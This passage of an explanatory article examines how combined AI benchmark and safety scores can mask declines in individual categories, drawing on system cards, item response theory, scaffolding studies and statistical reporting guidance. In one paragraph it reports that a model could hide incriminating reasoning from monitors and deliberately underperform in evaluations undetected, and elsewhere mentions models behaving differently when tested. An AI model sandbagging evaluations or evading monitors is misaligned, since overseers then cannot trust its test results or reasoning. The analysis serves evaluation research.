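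Both figures exclude the change that Zhang and colleagues expected from chance, which they estimated by resampling the answers to the plain questions and treating some as answers to questions containing the made-up words. Without this correction, noise alone would make the worst-affected tenth look bad. They note that subtracting the average effect of chance does not give an unbiased estimate of the remaining effect.

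The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so one model's failures would not help predict another's. (OODSelect's subsets, by contrast, carried over to new models trained on the same data.) For a single model, the effect was partly repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 other kinds of irrelevant text, such as web pages or earlier questions and answers, its changes on MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of 0.37 between kinds of text.

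Prompting GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its loss on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions from 19.7 points to 6.4. Further training sometimes increased such losses even as overall scores rose. The fine-tuned version of Gemma 4 12B scored 78.5% on MMLU, up from 58.5% for the base model, but its loss on the worst-affected tenth grew from 24.5 points to 40.7. Some of that growth may reflect the higher starting score, which leaves more room to fall.

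## Safety scores and the categories inside them

Developers report safety test results in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. Some cards give both a total score and the category scores behind it, so readers can check what the total hides.

### Category tables in system cards

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published the system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. One of its tests consists of deliberately difficult harmful requests. An automatic grader checks whether each answer breaks OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of answers that do not. The older model o1 and the newer o3 have the same total:

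| Category | o1 | o3 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening harassment | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Sexual exploitation | 0.95 | 0.94 | −1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.90 | 0.91 | +1 |
| Hateful threats | 0.91 | 0.82 | −9 |
| Illicit, non-violent | 0.92 | 0.91 | −1 |
| Illicit, violent | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.85 | 1.00 | +15 |
| Total | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |

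From o1 to o3, the rate of unsafe answers doubled for hateful threats, from 9% to 18%, and fell from 15% to zero for self-harm instructions. OpenAI describes o3 as "approximately on par" with o1, which is true of the overall score.

If all seven categories counted equally, these changes would add up to a rise of 0.7 points, small enough to disappear in rounding. OpenAI does not give the categories' weights or sizes, so the drop on hateful threats could mean one more unsafe answer out of 11 or nine more out of 100. The only size it gives is 30 prompts, for extremist propaganda in a separate, easier test. On those prompts, o4-mini scored 0.93 and the other two models scored 1.00, a difference of two answers.

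OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. Scores rose in 12 of 13 categories and fell in one, extremism, from 93.3% to 92.5%. The addendum gives no overall score, but a simple average of the 13 scores would have risen from 74.6% to 87.8%.

About two-thirds of that rise would have come from two new categories. The score for emotional reliance on ChatGPT rose from 0.507 to 0.976, and the score for mental health from 0.273 to 0.926. OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score low on them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how OpenAI selected the cases, as with the 115 problems that Hakim chose because large models failed them. Without the two new categories, the average would have risen by 5.4 points.

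The October version also scored 0.4 and 0.5 points lower in two of six categories of requests that combined text and images, although the plain average of the six rose by 0.1. Chance could easily explain changes this small. A safety average would also have left out a drop in factual accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, the share of right answers fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%.

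OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also breaks its safety results down by category. OpenAI reports that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the tests with difficult prompts. In the image tests, Astra scored lower than Sol on hate, but OpenAI notes that the decline is not statistically significant. If the category is small, this is only weak reassurance, because only a large decline would be significant.

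OpenAI also warns readers not to compare these scores with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change. Two cards may therefore weight the same kinds of request differently. This could produce a Simpson's paradox, in which the overall score rises even though the score for every kind of request falls, or the reverse.

These tables don't cover some safety properties. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, because Astra can control it better and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

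### Training against one bias

Training that makes a model safer in one category can make it less safe in another. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* describes an experiment with BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. In one BBQ question, parents choose between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model must say which teacher is bad. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous. Their text does not contain the answer, so the right choice is an option such as "Not answerable". The other half include details that determine the answer, for example that the female teacher had many bad reviews.

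The researchers trained three small models on questions about gender only. They used direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a preferred answer more likely and a rejected answer less likely. Then they tested the models on BBQ's other kinds of bias as well. Total accuracy rose for every kind of bias in all three models. But on questions about physical appearance, accuracy fell in the ambiguous half:

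| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% to 77.8% | 47.3% to 72.5% | 68.7% to 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% to 43.3% | 68.0% to 88.2% | 62.8% to 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% to 85.7% | 66.9% to 75.6% | 77.5% to 80.7% |

Accuracy fell on one half of the questions but rose by more on the other, so the overall score masked the drop. The researchers call this Simpson's paradox, but that would require accuracy to fall on both halves while the overall score rose.

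A reversal was impossible for Qwen because it answered the same 1,576 questions before and after training. Mistral, however, gave 105 invalid answers before training and only one afterwards. The researchers left invalid answers out of the denominator, so the weights of the two halves shifted slightly, which changed Mistral's total by less than 0.1 points. If invalid answers counted as wrong, Mistral's decline on ambiguous questions would be 7.6 points instead of 11.0.

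The total rose partly because BBQ has equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions. If the score changes for each type had stayed the same but more than about 59% of the questions had been ambiguous, Llama's total would have fallen. The threshold is about 70% for Mistral and 78% for Qwen.

A change in the models' default answer could explain part of this pattern, as it did in the test with only prime numbers. A model that chooses "Not answerable" less often will do worse on ambiguous questions and better on clear ones. The researchers measured only accuracy, so their results do not show whether the new wrong answers followed stereotypes. They also acknowledge that they could not fully separate the models' learning about bias from their learning about the question format.

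Physical appearance was the only kind of bias on which all three models clearly got worse in ambiguous contexts. Llama also lost 5.6 points on sexual orientation and 4.0 on disability. The study lists a 2.1-point loss for Qwen on sexual orientation, but this looks like a misprint, since the study's other figures imply a loss of one question out of 432.

Separate scores for ambiguous and clear questions would still have hidden these declines, because average accuracy on ambiguous questions across all kinds of bias rose by 2.8 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

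### Item response theory

A total safety score hides less if its categories rise and fall together. If a single trait determined how models respond to every kind of harmful request, a model that improved in one category would usually improve in the others. Researchers can test whether there is such a trait using item response theory, a set of methods psychologists developed for analysing exams.

The most common version describes the chance that a model passes an item as

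P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. In a safety test, "ability" means a tendency to give the answer the test rewards, such as a refusal.

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If the discrimination is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance and a model one unit below has a 12% chance. If the discrimination is only 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the item's result is much weaker evidence of which model is safer.

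Researchers estimate all these numbers together from a table of which models passed which items. They can also give each model several abilities and let each item depend on them to different degrees. If several abilities predict the answers much better than one, a single score combines abilities that can change independently.

Counting abilities in this way shows how existing models differ from each other, but not how further training would change any one of them. Even if two abilities go together in today's models, the next model could be strong in one and weak in the other.

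### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied these methods to results from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The team estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. Then, for the 134 models with complete scores, they used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could explain why the abilities are correlated.

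One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. If the eight abilities had been unrelated, one factor would have explained roughly an eighth of the variation at most, so the benchmarks do have something in common. But one factor fitted the correlations poorly, and the researchers chose three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks grade answers |
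|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Specialised scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Text matching |

The count of three factors is uncertain because different statistical criteria favoured two or three. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that they cannot determine the number from their data.

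It is also uncertain what the factors mean, because they match the grading methods exactly. AdvBench contains direct harmful requests, much like HarmBench, yet it shares a factor with Health-ORSC, a health benchmark. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks that grade answers by matching text. Some of the apparent differences between kinds of safety may therefore be differences between graders. Grading every benchmark's answers with the same judge would test this.

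The clearest result is a trade-off within the first factor, whose four benchmarks all use language models as judges. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Models with high ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to have low ability on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can therefore improve its safety average by refusing more requests, harmful and harmless alike.

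A stricter model's overall score can rise or fall depending on how the benchmarks are weighted. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard penalises refusing harmless ones. Suppose a stricter model gains 10 points on each of the five, loses 30 on OR-Bench-Hard and stays the same on the other two. Its average over the eight benchmarks rises by 2.5 points, but if every item counts equally, its score falls by about 2.4 points. This is because OR-Bench-Hard is by far the largest benchmark, with 26% of the items left after the researchers removed uninformative ones.

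Models with similar abilities can also differ widely in their individual answers. Of the 8,911 pairs among the 134 models, 41 were so close that a 40-item test could not distinguish them on any benchmark. These pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total.

### Finding a change in one category from the pattern of answers

Item response theory can also help detect a change that barely affects the total score. Once researchers know how difficult each item is, they can use a measure called person fit to check whether a model's answers form a plausible pattern. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones looks suspicious even if its total is normal.

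Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person fit on 196 HarmBench items. They told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only in its weakest category of harm. Extra caution raised the estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units when it applied to every item, but by only 0.24 to 0.35 units when it was limited to the weakest category. A comparison of total scores could easily miss the smaller change.

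Person fit flagged 90% of the runs in which models were cautious only in their weakest category. It flagged 35% of the runs in which they were cautious on every item, because those answers looked like the normal answers of a safer model. The researchers had set the threshold to flag 10% of unaltered models.

In this experiment, one category improved instead of declining. The same check might reveal a hidden decline, but only if the decline made the pattern of answers unusual. The researchers also used prompts to produce the changes, and they caution that models trained to behave differently in tests might be harder to detect.

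### Safety and reasoning in the same total

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, uses a version of item response theory that measures several abilities. It analyses 100 models on ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions in total. The method found two main abilities that matched these two groups, even though its input did not include the benchmarks' categories.

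This result is compatible with the three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. Ai2 included reasoning benchmarks, and the largest differences between models were then in reasoning and in safety as a whole. Finer differences within safety are harder to see in such a mix. Ai2 notes that other benchmarks could produce other abilities.

Six of the ten safety benchmarks correlated strongly with the safety ability, at between 0.84 and 0.91 in absolute value. All six test how models respond to harmful requests or jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. BBQ had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and hardly correlated at all with safety. A model may get a BBQ question wrong by mixing up who did what rather than by relying on a stereotype.

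WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning. The test counts a lack of dangerous knowledge as safe, so models that reason better usually score worse. A new model with better reasoning could therefore score higher on BBQ and lower on WMDP without any change in how it responds to harmful requests. A large enough gain on BBQ could also hide a real increase in harmful answers.

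In Ai2's results, the plain benchmark average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their performance on randomly chosen unseen questions. BenchMIRT was better at predicting whether a model would pass an unseen question. It was correct 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a prediction based on the model's benchmark average. Knowing about separate abilities helps to explain a model's results, but it may add little when the goal is only to rank models on more questions of the same mix. All the models in the analysis date from March 2025 or earlier.

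### Several abilities inside one benchmark

Even a benchmark for a single behaviour can combine several abilities. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a Stanford University suite that averages five benchmarks. Four of them test whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of these four, the 81 models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, so the scores hardly distinguished the models. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, still showed large differences. A 10-point fall on HarmBench would lower the five-benchmark average by only two points.

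After Stewart and colleagues removed two items, HarmBench contained 199 direct requests, 99 requests with a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They compared statistical models that assume a single ability with ones that assume a separate ability for each group. They fitted both kinds to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the rest. The best single-ability model assigned the correct outcome a typical probability of 72%. The three-ability model assigned it 77% and was better in all five random splits of the data.

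Copyright differed most from the other groups. Its scores had correlations of 0.45 with direct requests and 0.60 with contextual requests, while those two groups had a correlation of 0.79 with each other. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends partly on whether it has memorised the lyric, as well as on whether it tends to refuse such requests. Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright items were much less closely related to safety than its other items were.

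Without the copyright items, two abilities still predicted answers better than one, but the typical probability rose only from about 75% to 76%. The evidence that direct and contextual requests measure different things is therefore much weaker.

Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. When they matched models on overall refusal ability, the two companies' models still differed significantly on 13 of the 398 items. When they matched models separately within each of the three groups, only one item still showed a significant difference. This would happen if the overall score hid differences in the models' strengths across the groups. However, matching within groups uses fewer items, including the ones being tested, so it may also have masked some real differences between the companies.

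### How reliable a combined safety score is

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are software that controls how a model works on a task. ReAct lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools, the multi-agent scaffold lets several copies of a model review an answer, and map-reduce splits a task into pieces and combines the results. The study includes 60,112 graded answers.

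The total for the multi-agent scaffold is a clear example of masking:

| Change from direct use (points) | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias (BBQ) | −0.21 | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | +0.63 | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| Needless refusals (XSTest and OR-Bench) | −5.24 | −0.48 | +6.68 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | +0.28 | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| All four combined | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

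Before the experiment, Gringras decided to treat any change in the total score within two points as negligible. The multi-agent scaffold's effect on the total counted as negligible, although its score on social bias fell by more than seven points.

Averaging over models hid changes as well. Map-reduce barely affected the combined sycophancy score, but Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with it and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better.

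Some of these changes reflect the method of testing rather than a change in behaviour. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, the parts of the system that worked on the pieces rarely received the answer options. In a separate test with matched questions, 33.7% of answers were non-sycophantic in multiple-choice format and 53.3% in open-ended format, though the two formats also had different graders. Gringras calculated that replacing the language-model judge with a simple keyword check for refusals would have changed four of five findings. This makes it more plausible that grading methods influenced Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' three factors.

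The model totals in the study also have unequal weights. Without a scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.6% and Opus scored 85.2%. But Gemini's total leaves out sycophancy, the benchmark with the lowest scores. Opus scored 49% on sycophancy, according to an earlier account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. On the other three benchmarks alone, Opus would have scored about 94% and come out ahead of Gemini. (Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus and warns that this may have favoured it.)

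Gringras also estimated the reliability of a combined safety score with a coefficient called G. In its simplest form, it is

G = V_model/(V_model + V_error)

Here V_model is the variation from lasting differences between models, and V_error is the variation from models changing rank between benchmarks or test conditions. G is close to 1 if the same models are safest on every benchmark, and close to 0 if the order changes completely from one benchmark to the next.

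The earlier account estimated G at 0.000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.752. It concluded that no combined score was reliable at all and that reporting results separately was "a mathematical necessity". The interval is too wide to support this. It includes zero, which would make the combined score worthless, but also values near 0.75, which would mean that about three-quarters of the variation in the score reflects lasting differences between models. An estimate of exactly zero is also less informative than it looks, because estimates of V_model can come out negative when data are scarce, and analysts usually replace them with zero.

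In the October 2026 version, Gringras revised G to 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, and dropped the claim that the true value is zero. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to narrow the interval. Gringras argues that a score with such uncertain reliability should not decide whether a company releases a model. That argument holds even if the true reliability turns out to be high, because a company deciding now could not know that.

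## Reporting results by category

If a combined score is too unreliable for deciding whether a model is safe to release, developers can publish a separate result for each category, a practice called disaggregation. Along with each score, readers need the number of items in the category, a margin of error and the change since the previous model.

Take the earlier benchmark with 950 majority items and 50 minority items. With plausible numbers of flips, a full report might look like this:

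| Category | Items | New score | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 950 | 84.0% ± 2.3 | 62 | 100 | +4.0 ± 2.6 |
| Minority | 50 | 40.0% ± 13.6 | 17 | 2 | −30.0 ± 14.9 |
| All items | 1,000 | 81.8% ± 2.4 | 79 | 102 | +2.3 ± 2.6 |

The margins are set at the 95% level, so about 95% of ranges calculated this way contain the true value. Chance could explain the rise in the total, but it is unlikely to explain the fall in the minority category.

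The flip counts come from item-level results, which show how each model did on every item. If a developer publishes these results, outsiders can group the items in ways the developer did not consider, such as by whether a photograph was taken at night.

*SleuthBench* (2026) shows why the number of questions in each category matters. It compares six models on questions about data tables, first with Python alone and then with an added tool. With the tool, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score rose from 80.0% to 82.1%, but its score on data quality fell from 86.8% to 85.5%. Each model answered 76 questions on data quality, so the fall amounts to one question.

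The same results show that a category score can also hide a change. Across the six models, 382 of 456 answers on data quality were fully correct without the tool and 383 with it. But partly correct answers fell from 24 to 12, and wrong answers rose from 50 to 61. Because the 456 answers cover only 76 questions, a few questions could account for the whole increase.

Researchers have called for this kind of reporting since at least 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a model and break its results down by factors such as age, gender and skin type. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues called for breakdowns in AI evaluation generally. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they want developers to choose features of the problems that might affect performance, report results by those features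 and make evaluation results public. They also say benchmarks must change, because a breakdown cannot reveal a weakness that the items do not test. For example, breaking down the results of the test made only of prime numbers would not have shown performance on composites.

### How many items a category needs

A category score estimates how a model would do on similar items. If it scores p on n independent items, the 95% margin is about

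1.96 × √(p × (1 − p)/n)

A score of 70% on 50 items has a 95% margin of error of 12.7 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% range of 74% to 89%.

Measuring a change is harder, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose a model's true accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a 5% significance test. If the old and new models answer separate random samples, the number of items each model needs is

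n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35)/0.05²

or roughly 1,400. With 100 items per model, the size of several MMLU subjects, the test would detect the five-point fall only about 11% of the time, and a fall would have to reach about 19 points for the chance to be 80%. A category table without a significant decline is therefore weak evidence that nothing got worse.

### Comparing answers to the same items

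Developers usually give both models the same items, which makes the comparison more precise. If the items happen to be unusually hard, both scores drop, and much of the effect cancels out. What remains uncertain depends on the flips, which McNemar's test also uses. With d for the share of items that flip and δ for the change in accuracy, the margin for the change is

1.96 × √((d − δ²)/n)

The number of items needed to detect the same five-point fall now depends on how often the models disagree:

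| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Total flips | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5% | about 155 |
| 10% | 5% | 15% | about 470 |
| 15% | 10% | 25% | about 780 |
| 24.5% | 19.5% | 44% | about 1,380 |

In the last row, the two models' right and wrong answers are unrelated, so testing both on the same items saves nothing. Real models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, but the saving can still be small. In the Jigsaw example, Qwen3-VL's 4B and 30B models disagreed on 36% of the questions, and would have disagreed on 43% if their answers had been unrelated.

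Readers who see only the two scores and their margins cannot make this calculation. ISED warns that if one model gets 83 of 100 questions right and another gets 87, their ranges overlap and there may be no statistical reason to think the second is better. That is correct here, because even if every flip favoured the second model, there would be only four, and four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

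But a difference can be unlikely to be due to chance even when the ranges overlap. Suppose an old model gets 35 of the 50 items in a category right, and a new model gets 27 right, all of which the old model also got right. The ranges, 57–83% and 40–68%, overlap. Yet all eight results that changed went the same way, which would happen by chance only one time in 128.

### These items or items like them

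The margins above account for the fact that a different set of items might have given a different result. Some readers only want to know how well a model does on the items in the benchmark. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call this benchmark accuracy and distinguish it from generalized accuracy, performance on all the items that could have been in the benchmark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their study as NIST AI 800-3 in February 2026.

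Whether it is worth asking each question several times depends on whether the tester wants to measure benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. For example, in a category with 50 items, a model might always get 30 right, always get 10 wrong and get the other 10 right half the time, for an average of 70%. If the tester asks each question once, the margin of error is 6.2 points for benchmark accuracy and 12.7 for generalized accuracy. Asking each question ten times reduces the first margin to 2.0 points but the second only to 11.3, because repetition does not add new items.

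Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Xu and Wu's 50 answers per question gave strong evidence about which benchmark questions GPT-5.5 had got worse at, but much weaker evidence about how it would do on new questions.

### False alarms in a long table

The more categories a developer tests, the more declines will appear by chance. If a developer tests all 57 MMLU subjects for a decline at the 5% level and none has really changed, the tests will flag almost three on average. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 95%.

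The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each subject would be tested at about 0.09%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it makes real declines much harder to detect. In the example with separate samples, the number of items needed to detect a five-point fall would rise from roughly 1,400 to about 3,000.

In 1995, the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict correction. It aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results below a chosen level, such as 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place k with k/m × 0.05, where m is the number of tests. The analyst then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold and flags it along with every smaller one. For ten categories, the results might be:

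| Place | p-value | Threshold | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 to 10 | 0.150 or more | 0.030 to 0.050 | No |

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags the second category, even though it misses its own threshold, because the fourth category meets its threshold. The analyst would have flagged five categories without a correction and only one with Bonferroni. The procedure's guarantee on the false discovery rate holds when the tests are independent and under some forms of positive correlation. Categories that share items need more care.

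Any correction for multiple comparisons depends on which tests the analyst includes. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how factors such as web search affect models' answers, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to a named set of main tests. It treats separate analyses of individual benchmarks, including the bias test BBQ, as exploratory and reports their p-values uncorrected. This division is reasonable as long as readers treat a decline on one benchmark as a reason to investigate further.

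Developers should also choose the categories before they see any results. Otherwise they can hide a decline by merging categories. For example, a 30-point fall on 50 items becomes a 3-point fall if they add 450 items on which scores did not change. A critic can also keep splitting categories until a small one shows a decline. If an unplanned breakdown reveals a worrying result, a test on new items can show whether it is real.

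### Borrowing strength from other items

Mixed models can get more information out of small categories. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the simplest kind, in which "random effects" represent each group's deviation from an overall average. In military testing, for example, a group might be all the trials on one day. For a benchmark, a mixed model could take the form

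log(P/(1 − P)) = ability of the model + effect of the category + easiness of the item

where P is the chance of a right answer. The analyst assumes that the category effects follow a bell curve, estimates its width from the data and does the same for the items. If 21 other models find an item easy, a failure on it lowers the estimate for the 22nd model more than a failure on a hard item would. Item response theory uses answers in much the same way.

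Keller and colleagues fitted generalized linear mixed models, which suit right-or-wrong answers, to results from 22 AI models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, explains that when the method's assumptions fit the data, its estimates of generalized accuracy are close to the plain averages but have narrower margins of error. The method needs more assumptions than averaging does, although analysts can check some of them.

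The results also show how to make category scores more precise. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. On the table task, performance varied less between attempts at the same question than on the logic task, but more between questions. Adding questions would therefore be the best way to improve the table estimate, while repeating attempts would help more on the logic task than on the table task.

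On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Grouping results by those labels would therefore do little to separate questions that are easy for models from those that are hard.

*Measuring LLM Effectiveness* argues more strongly for statistical models. It calls the approach in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 2024 Anthropic paper that gives formulas for the error margins of plain averages, "not wrong statistically, but very myopic". Its reason is that generalized linear models have existed for about 50 years and handle nearly all variations of the problem.

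### How a mixed model can hide a decline

If a mixed model treats categories as random effects, it moves their estimates toward the average, and it moves small categories the most. In a simple version, the estimated change for a category is

B × observed change + (1 − B) × average change

with

B = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the typical spread of the true changes between categories, and SE is the standard error of the observed change.

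Suppose categories improve by three points on average, with a τ of five points, and one category of 50 items falls by 20 points, with a standard error of 8. B is 25/(25 + 64), or 0.28, so the mixed model estimates a fall of only 3.5 points. The observed fall is significant because it exceeds its margin of error of 15.7 points, but the estimated fall is not, because it is smaller than its margin of 8.3 points. With 1,000 items in the category, the standard error would be about 1.8 points and the estimated fall 17.4 points.

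This adjustment is right if the true changes follow a bell curve, because a 20-point fall on 50 items would then be mostly bad luck. But training may damage one skill and leave the others unchanged, for example when a developer trains a model to refuse one kind of request. The mixed model would then hide a real decline, because such an outlier is almost impossible under a bell curve. Analysts can reduce this risk by publishing the raw change next to the adjusted one, and by testing the category again with more items when the two differ widely.

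### What current guidance asks for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance, for public comment in January 2026. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), it includes the advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results".

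The Princeton researchers want the final version to ask for more, including worst-case results, the severity of failures and how much results on each task vary between runs. They base this on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Two AI agents may both complete 70% of tasks, but one may always fail on the same 30% while the other fails on different tasks each time. A company could keep only the first agent away from the tasks it would fail. A single run cannot distinguish the two, even with item-level results.

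In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, issued *Best Practice*, which still cited the NIST draft. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to identify the parts of what they are measuring and measure them separately, or at least keep them from distorting the result. It calls summary statistics such as mean accuracy useful for headline comparisons but "insufficient on their own". It also recommends reporting margins of error, calculating how many items a test needs, and using worst-case statistics to assess risk. It describes preregistration, in which evaluators settle their methods and aims before collecting data, as best practice.

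These recommendations would make many hidden declines easier to find, but evaluators could keep full logs, as the network asks, without publishing them. The recommendations also exclude the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards, and tests of how models tend to behave, so they do not cover many of the safety tests in developers' system cards.

The network's advice on tuning prompts also makes it harder to report on small categories. To keep evaluators from tuning prompts on the items they report, the network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. A category of 50 items would then have only 10 to 15 left for the final result, and at a score of 70% the margin of error would be 23 to 28 points. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

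### What developers and evaluators publish

Public records usually lack the details a reader needs to check a category score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6%. This setting can affect some categories more than others, because a low limit cuts off answers to problems that need long solutions.

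The benchmarks themselves were also poorly documented. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the information that Reuel and colleagues looked for. Results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark came from a single party, so readers could rarely compare a developer's figure with an independent one. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

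Developers' own reports were the least complete. For 180 pairs with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% on average. Some settings may be available in documents outside the collection. These figures measure documentation rather than how often developers break down their scores, but they suggest readers would struggle to verify many of the breakdowns that exist.

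Reuel and colleagues propose attaching five labels to every score: the family of benchmarks, any combined index it belongs to, the benchmark, the split (their term for a category) and the metric. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH refers to its accuracy on the advanced mathematics split of a version called MATH-500. Ten of the 12 people they interviewed discussed the loss of such detail.

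### Objections to publishing more

A long table gives companies and critics more numbers to quote selectively. If a benchmark has 57 subjects of 100 items each, and 15% of answers flip at random between two equally good models, the largest gain in any subject would be about nine points by chance, and the largest loss would be about the same.

A company that publishes only a total can still report selectively by choosing which benchmarks to mention. A complete table at least lets readers see that the quoted subject is one of 57. A correction for multiple tests would also show that a nine-point change is unremarkable among so many subjects.

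However, few readers will study hundreds of rows. All the policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear conclusions, because they have little time to piece together technical details. The researchers' website therefore has a summary mode in plain language and a research mode that shows the settings and the differences between reports. Interviewees generally liked the site, but systematic tests of how well people understand it are still to come.

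A short report could give the total, every decline that remains significant after correction, and the results for any category where failures would be especially serious, with a link to the full table. Those categories should appear even without a significant change, because they often have too few tasks for a real change to reach significance.

The risk of leaking test content applies mainly to item-level results. Category scores reveal no questions, and a developer can publish which numbered items a model got right or wrong without releasing the questions themselves. But outsiders then cannot check whether the items are in the right categories or whether the answer key is correct. If the questions become public, later models may train on them, and some questions about weapons or cyberattacks are too dangerous to release.

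ISED recommends different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted institutions and developers. It also proposes keeping some items private to check whether models have trained on the public ones, but leaves open how many. Holding items back makes small categories smaller. If a tester publishes half of a 50-item category, a score of 70% on the 25 private items has a margin of error of 18 points.

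Independent testers can avoid some of this trade-off by writing new items. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with large vision-language models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

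## Separate scaling curves for task groups and model families

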